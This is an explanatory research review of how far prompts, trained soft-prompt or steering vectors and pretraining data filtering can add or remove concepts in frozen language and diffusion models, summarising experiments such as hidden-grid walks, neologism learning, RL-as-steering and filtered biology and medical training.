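*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) constructs an eight-layer transformer that uses a special mathematical function in its first layer and can approximate any continuous function with a short prompt. Wang et al. and Petrov et al. proved similar positive results as well as negative ones. In one of Petrov et al.'s constructions, a single trained vector contains one number for each possible one-word question, and that number encodes the answer. Petrov et al. point out that anyone who could write such a vector would already have all the answers.

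A more recent negative result covers prompts made of ordinary tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer of the standard type can be made to give every possible set of answers. This holds even if the prompt's length can grow as any fixed power of the answers' length. The main assumptions behind these results are:

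| Result | Weights | Prompt | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues: possible | Built to run programs | Ordinary tokens | Any computable function, with written steps |
| *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*: possible | Built, with a special first layer | Short | Any continuous function |
| Hsu and Lai: possible | Random, one attention layer | Computed vectors | Smooth functions of one input vector |
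| Wang and colleagues: impossible | A given single layer | Any vectors, any length | Two examples that share their last token |
| Yu and colleagues: impossible | Any standard transformer | Ordinary tokens, limited length | Every possible answer to certain questions |

In the first two results, the designer gives the weights the ability to follow a prompt, so little follows about models trained on text.

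Hsu and Lai's construction can't be explained this way, because its weights are random. It avoids the problem found by Wang and colleagues because its input is a single vector that differs between cases, so different inputs can attend to different parts of the prompt and make p vary. A single layer can't vary p this way when two examples end in the same token.

This method requires a very long prompt. Under Hsu and Lai's formula, halving the squared error can take about 64 times as many prompt vectors if the inputs can vary in ten independent ways. Sentences vary in many more ways than that, so the method is impractical for teaching a language model a concept.

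### Why the length of a prompt matters

Yu and colleagues also explain why adding more text to a prompt doesn't remove every limit. One reason is that there are far more long answers than short prompts. With ten possible symbols, there are 100,000 prompts of five symbols but 10 billion answers of ten symbols. If each prompt leads to one most likely answer, prompts of that length can't reach most of the answers. The prompt also has less influence when the answer is much longer than it, because the later tokens of the answer have so much other text to attend to.

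A very long prompt causes the opposite problem, taking up so much of the attention that the question has little effect. Yu and colleagues proved that if such a prompt produces a given answer to one question, it will produce that answer almost as readily for any other question with the same length and last token. But the length at which this happens depends on the model, and the theorem doesn't give it for real models, so it could be far longer than the prompts people use.

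These results appear to contradict those of Qiu and colleagues, who also use ordinary tokens. Yu and colleagues say there is no contradiction because Qiu and colleagues used a specially constructed transformer. That can't be the full explanation, since the theorem from Yu and colleagues applies to every transformer of the type they define, whatever its weights. The more important difference is probably that Qiu and colleagues let attention go entirely to the best-matching token, so a long prompt doesn't dilute it. Their model can also write out its working before it answers.

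A suitable prompt may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Searching for prompts often works in practice, so typical cases must be easier than the worst ones. But when a search fails, it may have missed a prompt that works.

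### A hidden grid in real language models

Trained language models fall between these extremes. Nobody built their weights to follow every possible prompt, but they have many layers, can process long texts and can write out intermediate steps. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well the models learn new concepts from a prompt.

In 2025, Park, Lee and colleagues found a case in which a prompt clearly changes what a model represents. They placed common, unrelated words on a grid and prompted the model with the words in the order of a random walk, in which each step goes to a neighbouring word. If "apple" is next to "river" on the grid, "apple river" can appear in the prompt. The model was never shown the grid, but after enough steps, the arrangement of the words in its activations came to resemble it.

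Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2-13B. They arranged words in 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 grids and in lines of 16 and 25. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. They measured whether words far apart on the grid or line were also far apart in the activations. The match generally improved as the prompt got longer, but in some combinations of model and layout it later got worse.

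They then tested whether the models could use what they had picked up. In one test, the model had to name a word that could come next in the walk. The models reliably chose a neighbouring word when the walk formed the beginning of their own response and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, even though only an instruction and a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the reply. The activations matched the layout about equally well in both conditions, and longer prompts of about 1,500 tokens didn't help.

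Even the successful condition is weak evidence that a model uses the grid. Every pair of neighbours has probably appeared many times, so a model can continue the walk by repeating a word that followed the current one earlier. The layout in the activations might be a by-product of this, since neighbouring words keep appearing in similar contexts.

### When the task needs the grid

A second test made simple copying less useful. After the walk, the prompt gave examples, usually ten, of a rule that links one position to another, such as "two steps down". The model then had to apply the rule to a word that was not in the examples. Because the words are unrelated, the model can infer the rule only if it represents each word's position.

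All four models did badly. Their best results were about 40 per cent, on the 4 by 4 grid, for rules of one step and two steps down. For the one-step rule, Lepori and colleagues calculated that choosing a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33 per cent of the time.

A different shortcut could produce much of the two-step result, which otherwise looks better because the two words never appear next to each other in the walk. On a 4 by 4 grid, the rule links the eight words in the top two rows to the eight in the bottom two. The six examples in this version use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, which leaves three words, one of them the right answer. A model that picked any word absent from the examples and the question would therefore also be right 33 per cent of the time, without using any information about the grid.

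Lepori and colleagues then wrote the layout into the prompt, giving each word's coordinates on a separate line. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the 4 by 4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. So the models could often work out the rule from the examples once they had the positions.

The coordinates probably help because they express the new structure in terms of numbered rows and columns, which are common in training data. "Two steps down" then means adding 2 to a number. This resembles the "bluebird" case. Someone who gives a model facts that its developers filtered out of the training data relies on the same effect. If a user knows the structure of a new concept, stating it seems much more likely to work than leaving the model to infer it from examples.

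Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had just failed to notice that the examples were related to the walk. They wrote a prompt with three complete rounds of walk and examples, all using the same 5 by 5 grid and the same rule, but the models still performed poorly. When the words appeared in the examples, their arrangement in the activations matched the grid less well than it had during the walk. This suggests another reason for the poor performance, which is that part of the grid's structure had been lost by the time the models had to use it.

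The grid is therefore close to an unused concept, although the model formed it from the prompt rather than during training. Lepori and colleagues didn't steer along the grid's directions, so they haven't shown that it has no effect.

### Does written reasoning help?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it could reconstruct the layout in words without relying on activations from the walk. Lepori and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with walks of 1,500 tokens or 1,500 pairs of neighbours. All four models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

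Several of them performed much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. A line is easier to reconstruct in writing because each word has at most two neighbours and the model can follow the chain from end to end. On a grid, most words have three or four neighbours, and the model has to fit them all together.

Both Gemini models were close to perfect when the prompt included the coordinates, so the rule was not the problem. Lepori and colleagues also asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk on a grid. The models did this fairly well but not perfectly, even though an answer counted as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size. A model can give that answer without knowing where any of the words are, so the models had the full layout for at most that share of walks.

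Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when Lepori and colleagues limited it to 128 tokens of reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash often did better when they switched reasoning off, especially at naming the next word on a line. They speculate that Flash then had to rely on its activations, which may have been more accurate than its written reasoning.

The reasoning models also received strong hints about the size of the grid and the fact that the examples linked one position to another. These hints raised accuracy on grids, but not to 100 per cent. The models still had to work out from the walk where each word belonged, whereas the list of coordinates had included those positions.

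## How much can a few trained vectors add to a frozen model?

Examples in a prompt often fail to teach a model a new structure, as Lepori and colleagues found with their hidden grids. Someone with plenty of examples and a copy of the model can instead train a single vector while every weight stays frozen. Gradient descent, which normally adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce error, adjusts only the vector, which can serve as a soft prompt or a steering vector. This is still training, and it takes a lot of computation because every step has to trace errors back through the network.

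The added vector is the same for every question. If a frozen model with that vector gives good one-sentence answers to questions that were not in the training examples, the vector can't contain the answers, so the network must already have been able to compute them. Trained vectors are therefore a useful test of what a frozen model lacks. But a vector of several thousand numbers can hold some content of its own. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) describes earlier work in which one trained vector made a frozen model reproduce a long text word for word.

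### A new word in the vocabulary

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model. They trained only each word's embedding, the vector the model looks up when the word appears in its input. Each embedding started as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single". To teach a word for flattery, they added a request to each of 700 questions, using the new word to ask for a flattering answer. A stronger model supplied three flattering answers to each question, and training made those answers more likely and Gemma's usual answers less likely.

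They tested seven concepts on 100 new questions. They also asked Gemma what each new word meant, had a stronger model condense its replies into an instruction, and put that instruction in the prompt in place of the word. A score of 100 per cent means that the answers matched the training examples:

| Concept | Usual answers | Training examples | Gap closed by the new word | Gap closed by the description |
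|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% |
| Short text | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery (judged, 1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% |
| Refusal (judged, 1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answers (judged, 1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% |

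The new words closed 92 per cent of the gap on average, and the descriptions closed 83 per cent. If a description in ordinary English works nearly as well as the trained vector, the model already had the concept, and training mostly gave it another name. Some of Gemma's synonyms were odd, such as "lack" for the new word for single-sentence answers, but asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

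Giving Gemma ten examples in the prompt worked far less well than the trained words. The comparison is uneven because the words were trained on 2,100 examples, but training can use more examples than a prompt can hold.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a concept with no ordinary name, which they called "likely". An answer counts as likely if a larger Gemini model gives it a clearly higher average probability than a reference answer. With the trained word, 67 per cent of answers were likely, compared with 28 per cent for a prompt containing five examples. However, they had trained this word together with one for short answers, and asking for a short answer produced likely ones 72 per cent of the time. Answers full of numbers are rarely short, and when they asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, only 24 per cent were likely. The prompt with examples reached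 11 per cent on the same request, so the trained word seems to capture something beyond brevity, but much of its success probably came from shorter answers.

### Familiar behaviour and unfamiliar facts

A trained word can compete with fine-tuning when the concept is simple. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B Instruct to answer in under 50 words or in language suited to schoolchildren. They compared a new word with 4,096 trainable numbers to a rank-8 LoRA with about 3.4 million. For children's language, the word closed 69 per cent of the gap and the LoRA closed 60 per cent. For short answers, the word closed 96 per cent, while the LoRA made the average answer longer than before because the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The LoRA's median answer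 closed 87 per cent of the gap.

This result is weak evidence about LoRA in general, because Park and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods and did not look for settings that suited the LoRA. Mistral had also already learned both concepts. An ordinary instruction closed 95 per cent of the gap for short answers and 86 per cent for children's language, and on the harder of the two it beat both kinds of training.

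Sastre and Rosá came closer to teaching something new. They trained a word's embedding on definitions of a concept instead of examples of it, using a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One concept was recasting, a technique in which a language teacher corrects a pupil by repeating the sentence in its right form. The training text had eight paragraphs in which the new word replaced "recasting". They then compared five instructions on 306 answers from schoolchildren, 215 of which contained mistakes:

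| Instruction to the model | Recasts when there is a mistake | Any correction when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of correcting | 23% | 8% |
| Avoid the technique (trained word) | 20% | 2% |
| Use the technique (trained word) | 62% | 54% |
| Use "recasting" (ordinary word) | 17% | 70% |
| Use "recasting", with all eight definitions | 94% | 90% |

With the ordinary word, Llama mostly pointed out mistakes explicitly, so it did not reliably connect the term with the technique. But the last row shows that it could already recast a sentence. The trained word connected the term with the technique less completely than the definitions did, though it interfered less with the rest of the task. Llama asked the required follow-up question in 98 per cent of replies with the trained word and 63 per cent with the definitions.

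To test a concept whose content was new to Llama, Sastre and Rosá invented the Austral Tower, a fictional landmark in Montevideo, and had another model write a 35-page encyclopedia article about it. They trained one new word on this article and another on Wikipedia's article about the Eiffel Tower. With the Eiffel Tower word, Llama answered factual questions correctly, wrote accurate summaries and made sensible analogies. With the Austral Tower word, Llama described the tower as a famous landmark associated with Montevideo but often got names, dates and heights wrong. When the prompt called for the tower's location, Buenos Aires and Montevideo were both likely next words.

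The test used only ten prompts per tower, and the failure has more than one possible cause. A 35-page article may be too much for one vector. The embedding also had to help predict many different passages, which favours what they have in common over any single date. Still, the same method recovered facts about the Eiffel Tower but not about an invented tower. The Eiffel Tower's height was already in the weights, so the vector only had to identify the tower.

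### Eight image and video models

The most thorough test of trained vectors comes from image generation. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps, predicting at each step how the picture should change. Developers often improve such models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many pictures, an automatic judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. The score, or reward, might measure whether a sign shows the requested text. Since every prompt asks for different text, one would expect this training to change the model's activations differently for each prompt.

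In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the improvement from RL they could reproduce by adding constant vectors to the original model. They chose public models that others had tuned with RL, froze the original versions, and added vectors to the output of each block (a layer of the network). The image model SD3.5-M gets 188 vectors, which differ between blocks, between image and text tokens, between early and late steps, and between the two passes the model makes at each step, one with the prompt and one without. The vectors don't change with the prompt, the random starting point, or the individual token within a type. Together they contain 0.29 million numbers, 1/65 as many as the LoRA trained by RL.

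They fitted the vectors, s, by minimising

E ‖v_base+s − v_RL‖²,

where v_base+s is the frozen model's predicted change to the noisy picture with the vectors added, v_RL is the tuned model's prediction for the same noisy picture, and E is the average over pictures, steps and prompts. The reward plays no part in the fitting. As a baseline, they averaged the changes that RL had caused in each block's output and added those averages instead. The table shows how much of the RL-tuned model's gain in reward each kind of vector reproduced:

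| Model | What the reward measures | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Predicted human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, with no penalty for drifting from the original | Predicted human preference | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct text in the picture | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects, as requested | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Predicted human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
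| FLUX.1-dev, all weights tuned | Predicted human preference | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Predicted human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video), all weights tuned | Rules for solving visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The image results are very consistent. The video results cover only two of the six models that Meral and colleagues examined, because the other four had not clearly improved on the reward.

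Vectors fitted on 64 different prompts did about as well on new prompts as vectors fitted on 10,000, so they can't have stored the requested text. The original SD3.5-M already had some of the ability. It wrote the exact text in 21 per cent of attempts, compared with 63 per cent for the RL-tuned model and 60 per cent for the frozen model with vectors. The vectors also reproduced the tuning's drawbacks. Tuning for human preference reduced the variety among pictures of the same prompt to 52 per cent of the original, and the vectors had the same effect.

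Matching a tuned model shows that suitable vectors exist, but RL might not find them without the tuned model as a guide. Meral and colleagues therefore used RL to train only the vectors on SD3.5-M, starting from zero. The vectors achieved 104.6 per cent of the fully tuned model's gain for text and 103.6 per cent for preference. Twenty-five human raters chose the resulting pictures over the fully tuned model's about half the time.

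### How one vector changes each picture differently

A constant can have different effects on different prompts because the frozen network combines it with activations that depend on the prompt. In SD3.5-M, each token has a query and a key, and attends most to tokens whose keys match its query. Suppose a patch of the picture gives a share m of its attention to the text, and a steering vector shifts every text key by the same δ. The share becomes m', where

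m'/(1 − m') = m/(1 − m) × exp(q·δ/√d).

Here q is the patch's query and d is the number of values in it. The shift δ is constant, but q is not.

Say that two patches each give the text 20 per cent of their attention, and that q·δ/√d is 1 for a patch on a blank shop sign and 0 for a patch of sky. The sign's share rises to about 40 per cent and the sky's stays at 20. If t is the average of what a patch reads from the text and p the average of what it reads from the picture, the patch's result changes by

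(m' − m)(t − p).

Because t contains "Rent A Bike Here" for one prompt and "Fall Colors" for another, the same vector makes the sign patch use more of whichever words the user asked for. In the real model, normalisation makes the shift vary somewhat between tokens, and the vectors also change what the text tokens contain.

Meral and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the text representations available to the image tokens. When these came from the unsteered model, the steered model kept only 20.5 per cent of the vectors' gain in text accuracy. The RL-tuned model kept 26.4 per cent of its gain under the same change, so its improvement depends on the same route from text to image. When the text representations came from the steered model instead, the RL-tuned model kept 95.2 per cent of its gain.

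### Why fitted vectors beat averages

Averaging the activation changes preserves whatever they have in common, whether or not it affects the picture. If RL makes sign patches attend to the text more and other patches attend to it less, those changes partly cancel in the average. Fitting instead searches for a constant that gives the right output after the later blocks process it.

For human preference, the average pointed in roughly the right direction but was too short. Scaling it to the length of the fitted vectors raised its gain from 0.95 to 1.23, close to their 1.42. For text accuracy, the main problem was direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted vectors that lay along the average, the rest still produced 96 per cent of their gain.

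The part of a fitted vector perpendicular to the average can be small. One set of vectors for text accuracy, initialized at the average and then fitted, ended with a cosine of 0.97 to the average, so the perpendicular part was only about a quarter as long as the part along it. Yet averaged vectors achieve about a fifth of the RL gain, while fitted ones achieve nearly all of it. Braun's steering vectors for language models were about as close to the true average difference, but that average may itself differ from the direction that works.

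A set of vectors fitted from zero did almost as well as the other set on text accuracy, although the cosine similarity between the two sets was only 0.33. So even if a fitted vector works, that doesn't show that the model represents the concept along one particular direction. And if a difference-of-means vector fails, some other constant vector might still work.

Fitted vectors can't reproduce arbitrary changes to the weights. Meral and colleagues replaced the RL updates with random ones of similar effect and fitted vectors to those. On preference, fitting removed 86.5 per cent of the error for the RL updates and 44 per cent for the random ones. On text, it removed 68.8 and 32.6 per cent, respectively.

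### Faces the model had never drawn

The vectors did less well when the tuning had taught the model something new. DreamBooth is a form of supervised fine-tuning, or training a model to reproduce given examples, that teaches an image model a new subject from a few pictures. Meral and colleagues used one image model to generate a picture of each of six fictional people from written descriptions, and another to redraw each person in nine more scenes. They trained a DreamBooth LoRA of FLUX.1-dev on each person's ten pictures, then fitted vectors to each tuned model as before. They also fitted a small LoRA with as many trainable numbers as the vectors.

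A face-recognition network measured how closely new pictures resembled the person. The table gives each method's share of the original LoRA's improvement:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 68% | 71% | 73% | 79% | 83% | 71% |
| LoRA of the same size | 82% | 85% | 81% | 89% | 91% | 85% |

The small LoRA did better than the vectors for all six people, by an average of about 11 percentage points. It had shown no detectable advantage on any of the RL-tuned image models in Meral and colleagues' comparison. But it fell about 14 points short of the original LoRA on the faces, so the vectors fall short only partly because they are constant. The rest of the gap may come from the small number of parameters or from the fitting.

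The 70 per cent figure measures how much of the similarity the vectors recovered, not how often the model drew the right person. With the vectors, the model could draw someone of the right general appearance who was recognisably somebody else. On four publicly available subjects, the vectors reached 73 to 95 per cent of the gain but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat. The Austral Tower experiment similarly produced the right general theme but the wrong details.

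### Trained vectors and mathematical reasoning

Language models show a similar pattern when the training is RL on mathematics problems. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one steering vector per layer with a reward for correct answers. On an 8-billion-parameter model, as Sinii and colleagues note, this adds about 0.0016 per cent to the number of parameters. These are the percentages of competition problems solved after training on similar problems:

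| Model | Before | Vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors came within about five points of full training and once did better. Much of what they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, which jumped from almost nothing to 51 per cent, was probably how to present an answer, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box in the required notation. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the untrained model solved 39 per cent of a standard set of 500 such problems with a different prompt and a more flexible grader.

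A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), supports that reading. It trained a single vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer, where no later layer can process it, closed more than half of the gap to full training. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Vectors at the next-to-last layer did somewhat better and acted mainly through the last layer's feedforward network. They made the model favour words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep it from finishing too early.

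### Does the training method matter?

Venhoff and colleagues compared RL with distillation, which is supervised training to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. They sorted the steps in each reasoning model's text into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result, and trained one vector for each kind. As the frozen base model wrote, the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever their next-token predictions differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add, and a small trained network set the strength. This method relied on far more outside help than that of Meral and colleagues, because a second model determined when to use each vector.

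With the vectors, base models recovered an average of 76 per cent of the gain from RL. For distillation, Venhoff and colleagues report 11 per cent, although the individual results in the paper average nearer 8. The clearest comparison is between three reasoning models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, which all solve at least 95 per cent of the problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Gain recovered, school problems | Gain recovered, two sets of competition problems |
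|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 94% | 60% and 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% and 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Distillation, then RL | 29% | 14% and 16% |

The control experiments suggest that the vectors themselves matter. In two of the RL-trained pairs, choosing a random kind of step cut recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent, and random vectors made the base model worse than using none. But the 32-billion-parameter model still recovered only half of the RL gain on the harder problems, so the claim that RL taught it only when to use skills it already had is too strong.

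This comparison uses the same base model, subject and measure, so the difference comes from the training method or what it taught, which are hard to separate. RL trains a model on its own answers, so it can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. Distillation can train a model on reasoning it would almost never have written. For distilled models, recovery was close to zero with the two smallest base models and about 15 to 20 per cent with the 14B and 32B ones. That would make sense if larger models can already use more of the teacher's methods, though the smallest two also differ from the others in design or earlier training. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of training vectors may simply work poorly for distilled models.

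Other results suggest that supervised training is not itself the problem. Hewitt and colleagues trained their new words on supervised examples and closed nearly the whole gap for flattery and refusal, concepts already well represented in Gemma. Sastre and Rosá used the same supervised method for both towers and had trouble only with the invented one. The novelty of the content therefore best explains most of the difference, and the training method matters largely because it determines how new the content can be.

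The choice of measure also exaggerates the contrast in the image experiments. The rewards measure whether the text is correct or the picture appealing, so many different pictures can score well, whereas a face has to match one person. The vectors recovered over 90 per cent of both rewards. On a stricter measure, how closely the frozen model's predictions match the tuned model's, they closed 88 per cent of the gap for preference and 69 per cent for text. The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the small LoRA beat the vectors on faces on the same test.

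A cleaner experiment would fine-tune an image model on pictures of someone it can already draw, such as a celebrity, and check whether trained vectors recover the whole gain. The reverse experiment would use RL to teach the model a face it has never seen. This may be impossible if the reward only accepts the right person, because the model would almost never draw that face by chance, leaving RL nothing to reinforce.

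## What happens when a concept is deliberately kept out of training?

Sastre and Rosá invented the Austral Tower, so they knew Llama had not been trained on it. For most concepts, nobody outside the developer can check what a model was trained on. Filtered training is the cleanest way to study a missing concept. Researchers remove a topic from the training data, train a model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on all the data. Any trace of the topic in the filtered model must come from other data or from text that the filter missed.

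Keeping a concept out of training takes a lot of compute, because each comparison needs at least one extra training run, so most of the models studied this way are small. But unlike the frequency counts of Merullo and colleagues, this method can show cause and effect.

### Removing the text or only the learning signal

Training reduces a language model's total error in predicting the next token,

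loss = −Σ wₜ log P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens),

where the weight wₜ is normally 1 for every token.

Suppose we want to keep medicine out of training, and the data contain the sentence "The nurse gave her insulin before lunch". Document filtering deletes the whole document. Token removal replaces "insulin" with a placeholder and sets its loss weight to 0. Loss masking also sets the loss weight to 0, but keeps the word. The model is never trained to predict "insulin", but it still receives the word as input and can use it to predict "before lunch". The errors on those later words can shape how the model represents insulin, so it may learn a good deal about a word that it rarely writes.

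### Biology with dangerous uses

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering documents on dual-use biology (knowledge that can be used for benefit or harm) out of the training data. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main training stage and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged, and removed only 5 per cent there.

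The models' remaining knowledge was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice benchmark for this kind of biology, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model is given each option separately and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

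The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one in both formats and scored at about chance in the second. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. They acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

### Does the prompt restore what the filter removed?

To test whether filtered models could use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so a model that has never been trained on a subject can still use a passage about it.

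The test is easy, though, because the answer is in the passage. It shows that the models can find a statement about unfamiliar biology, but not that they can reason with several new facts at once, which the models in Lepori and colleagues' study struggled to do with hidden grids.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a method similar to the trained vectors in the previous section. They optimised changes to the filtered models' activations so that the models would answer a small set of biology questions correctly, then tested the models on other questions. Scores rose surprisingly far in the multiple-choice format, but not when the prompt left out the answer options. The researchers suspect that the changes brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, the changes redirected what the weights could already compute without supplying the missing facts.

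The filtered models also resisted later retraining on related text more than ten times as long as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Training on unrelated text was enough to revive the suppressed knowledge, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. We would expect this difference if suppression leaves a concept in the model while filtering keeps most of it out.

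### How filtering changes with model size

O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size of model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a classifier to mark medical tokens and compared document filtering, token removal and loss masking.

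Each filter's effect can be expressed as a slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the computing power, the slowdown is 10. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal, and both figures grew with model size.

The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. In the kind of training Rathi and Radford used, computing power grows roughly with the square of model size, so their largest model used only about 900 times as much as their smallest. The figure therefore seems to rely on extending the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest one they trained. The trend with model size doesn't depend on that extension.

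Document filtering was less effective because medical text is scattered across most documents. Only 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens, but the document classifier removed just 18 per cent of documents, so many medical sentences stayed in the data. About half of the tokens it removed were not medical.

On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Token filtering also reduced the judged correctness of free-text medical answers, one of which described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The paper gives two figures for this reduction, a factor of 10 and a factor of 20.

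Some medical text presumably got through the filter, since the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### A probe can find a subject the model never learned

Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the small difference shrank as the models grew. But on the smallest models, probes for distinguishing neurology from infectious disease did much worse with token filtering than without it.

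The proposed explanation is that a filtered model can separate familiar text from unfamiliar text without knowing what the unfamiliar text means. This also made refusal easier to teach. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests.

Good separability can therefore come from a model's ignorance of a concept as well as its knowledge. If medical text were filtered out of a model's training data, a difference-of-means vector between medical and ordinary text might still have an excellent signal-to-noise ratio. The vector might even steer the model towards refusing, but it could hardly steer the model towards a correct diagnosis. This is a prediction, because Rathi and Radford did not try steering.

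### Chess without practice at answering check

Medicine is so broad that no one can say exactly which parts of it a model can still learn from the remaining text. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) uses narrower skills. Chess is its clearest example because the rules determine which moves are allowed.

Their chess models read records of games, one token per move, and predict the next move. When an opponent's piece attacks the king, the king is in check, and the player must move it, block the attack or capture the attacker. This happens in about 7 per cent of positions. In one set of models, Marosi and Antal masked the loss on every reply to check. The models still read those replies but never practised predicting them. These are the results for models with 64 million parameters:

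| | No practice at replying to check | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to moves that ignore the check | 48% | 2% |
| Positions where the top-ranked legal reply is the move actually played | 64% | 68% |

Choosing a legal reply at random would match the played move 30 per cent of the time. So the model without practice ranked the legal replies almost as well as the fully trained one, but it gave about half its probability to moves that would have been legal only if the king were not in check.

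Because the masked models' training games still included players' replies to check, Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models' top-ranked legal reply matched the move played in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models. Ranking moves by how common they are would do so in about 40 per cent.

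That test only compares legal replies, so a general sense of good moves could explain much of the result. A stricter test used pairs of positions with the same two quiet moves, one legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A model that ignores the board can't prefer the legal move both times. Fully trained models preferred the legal move both times in 93 to 97 per cent of pairs. Models that had never seen a check did so in 65 per cent of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78 per cent at 163 million, so they had evidently learned part of the rule from games without checks.

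### Corpus support

Marosi and Antal define a skill's corpus support, τ, as the contribution of all the other training data to that skill, measured in units of what the skill's own examples add. They estimated τ by varying the share f of replies to check included in the loss, a method they call thinning.

They assume that the model's prediction blends two sources, the skill's own examples with weight f and the rest of the data with weight τ. Real replies to check are always legal, so any probability on moves that leave the king under attack must come from the rest of the data. It follows that the odds of a legal reply rise in a straight line with f:

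odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0).

Here odds(1) belongs to the fully trained model and odds(0) to the model without practice, at the same level of general progress. Relative to full training, thinning then changes the logarithm of the odds by

ln[(f + τ)/(1 + τ)], where τ/(1 + τ) = odds(0)/odds(1).

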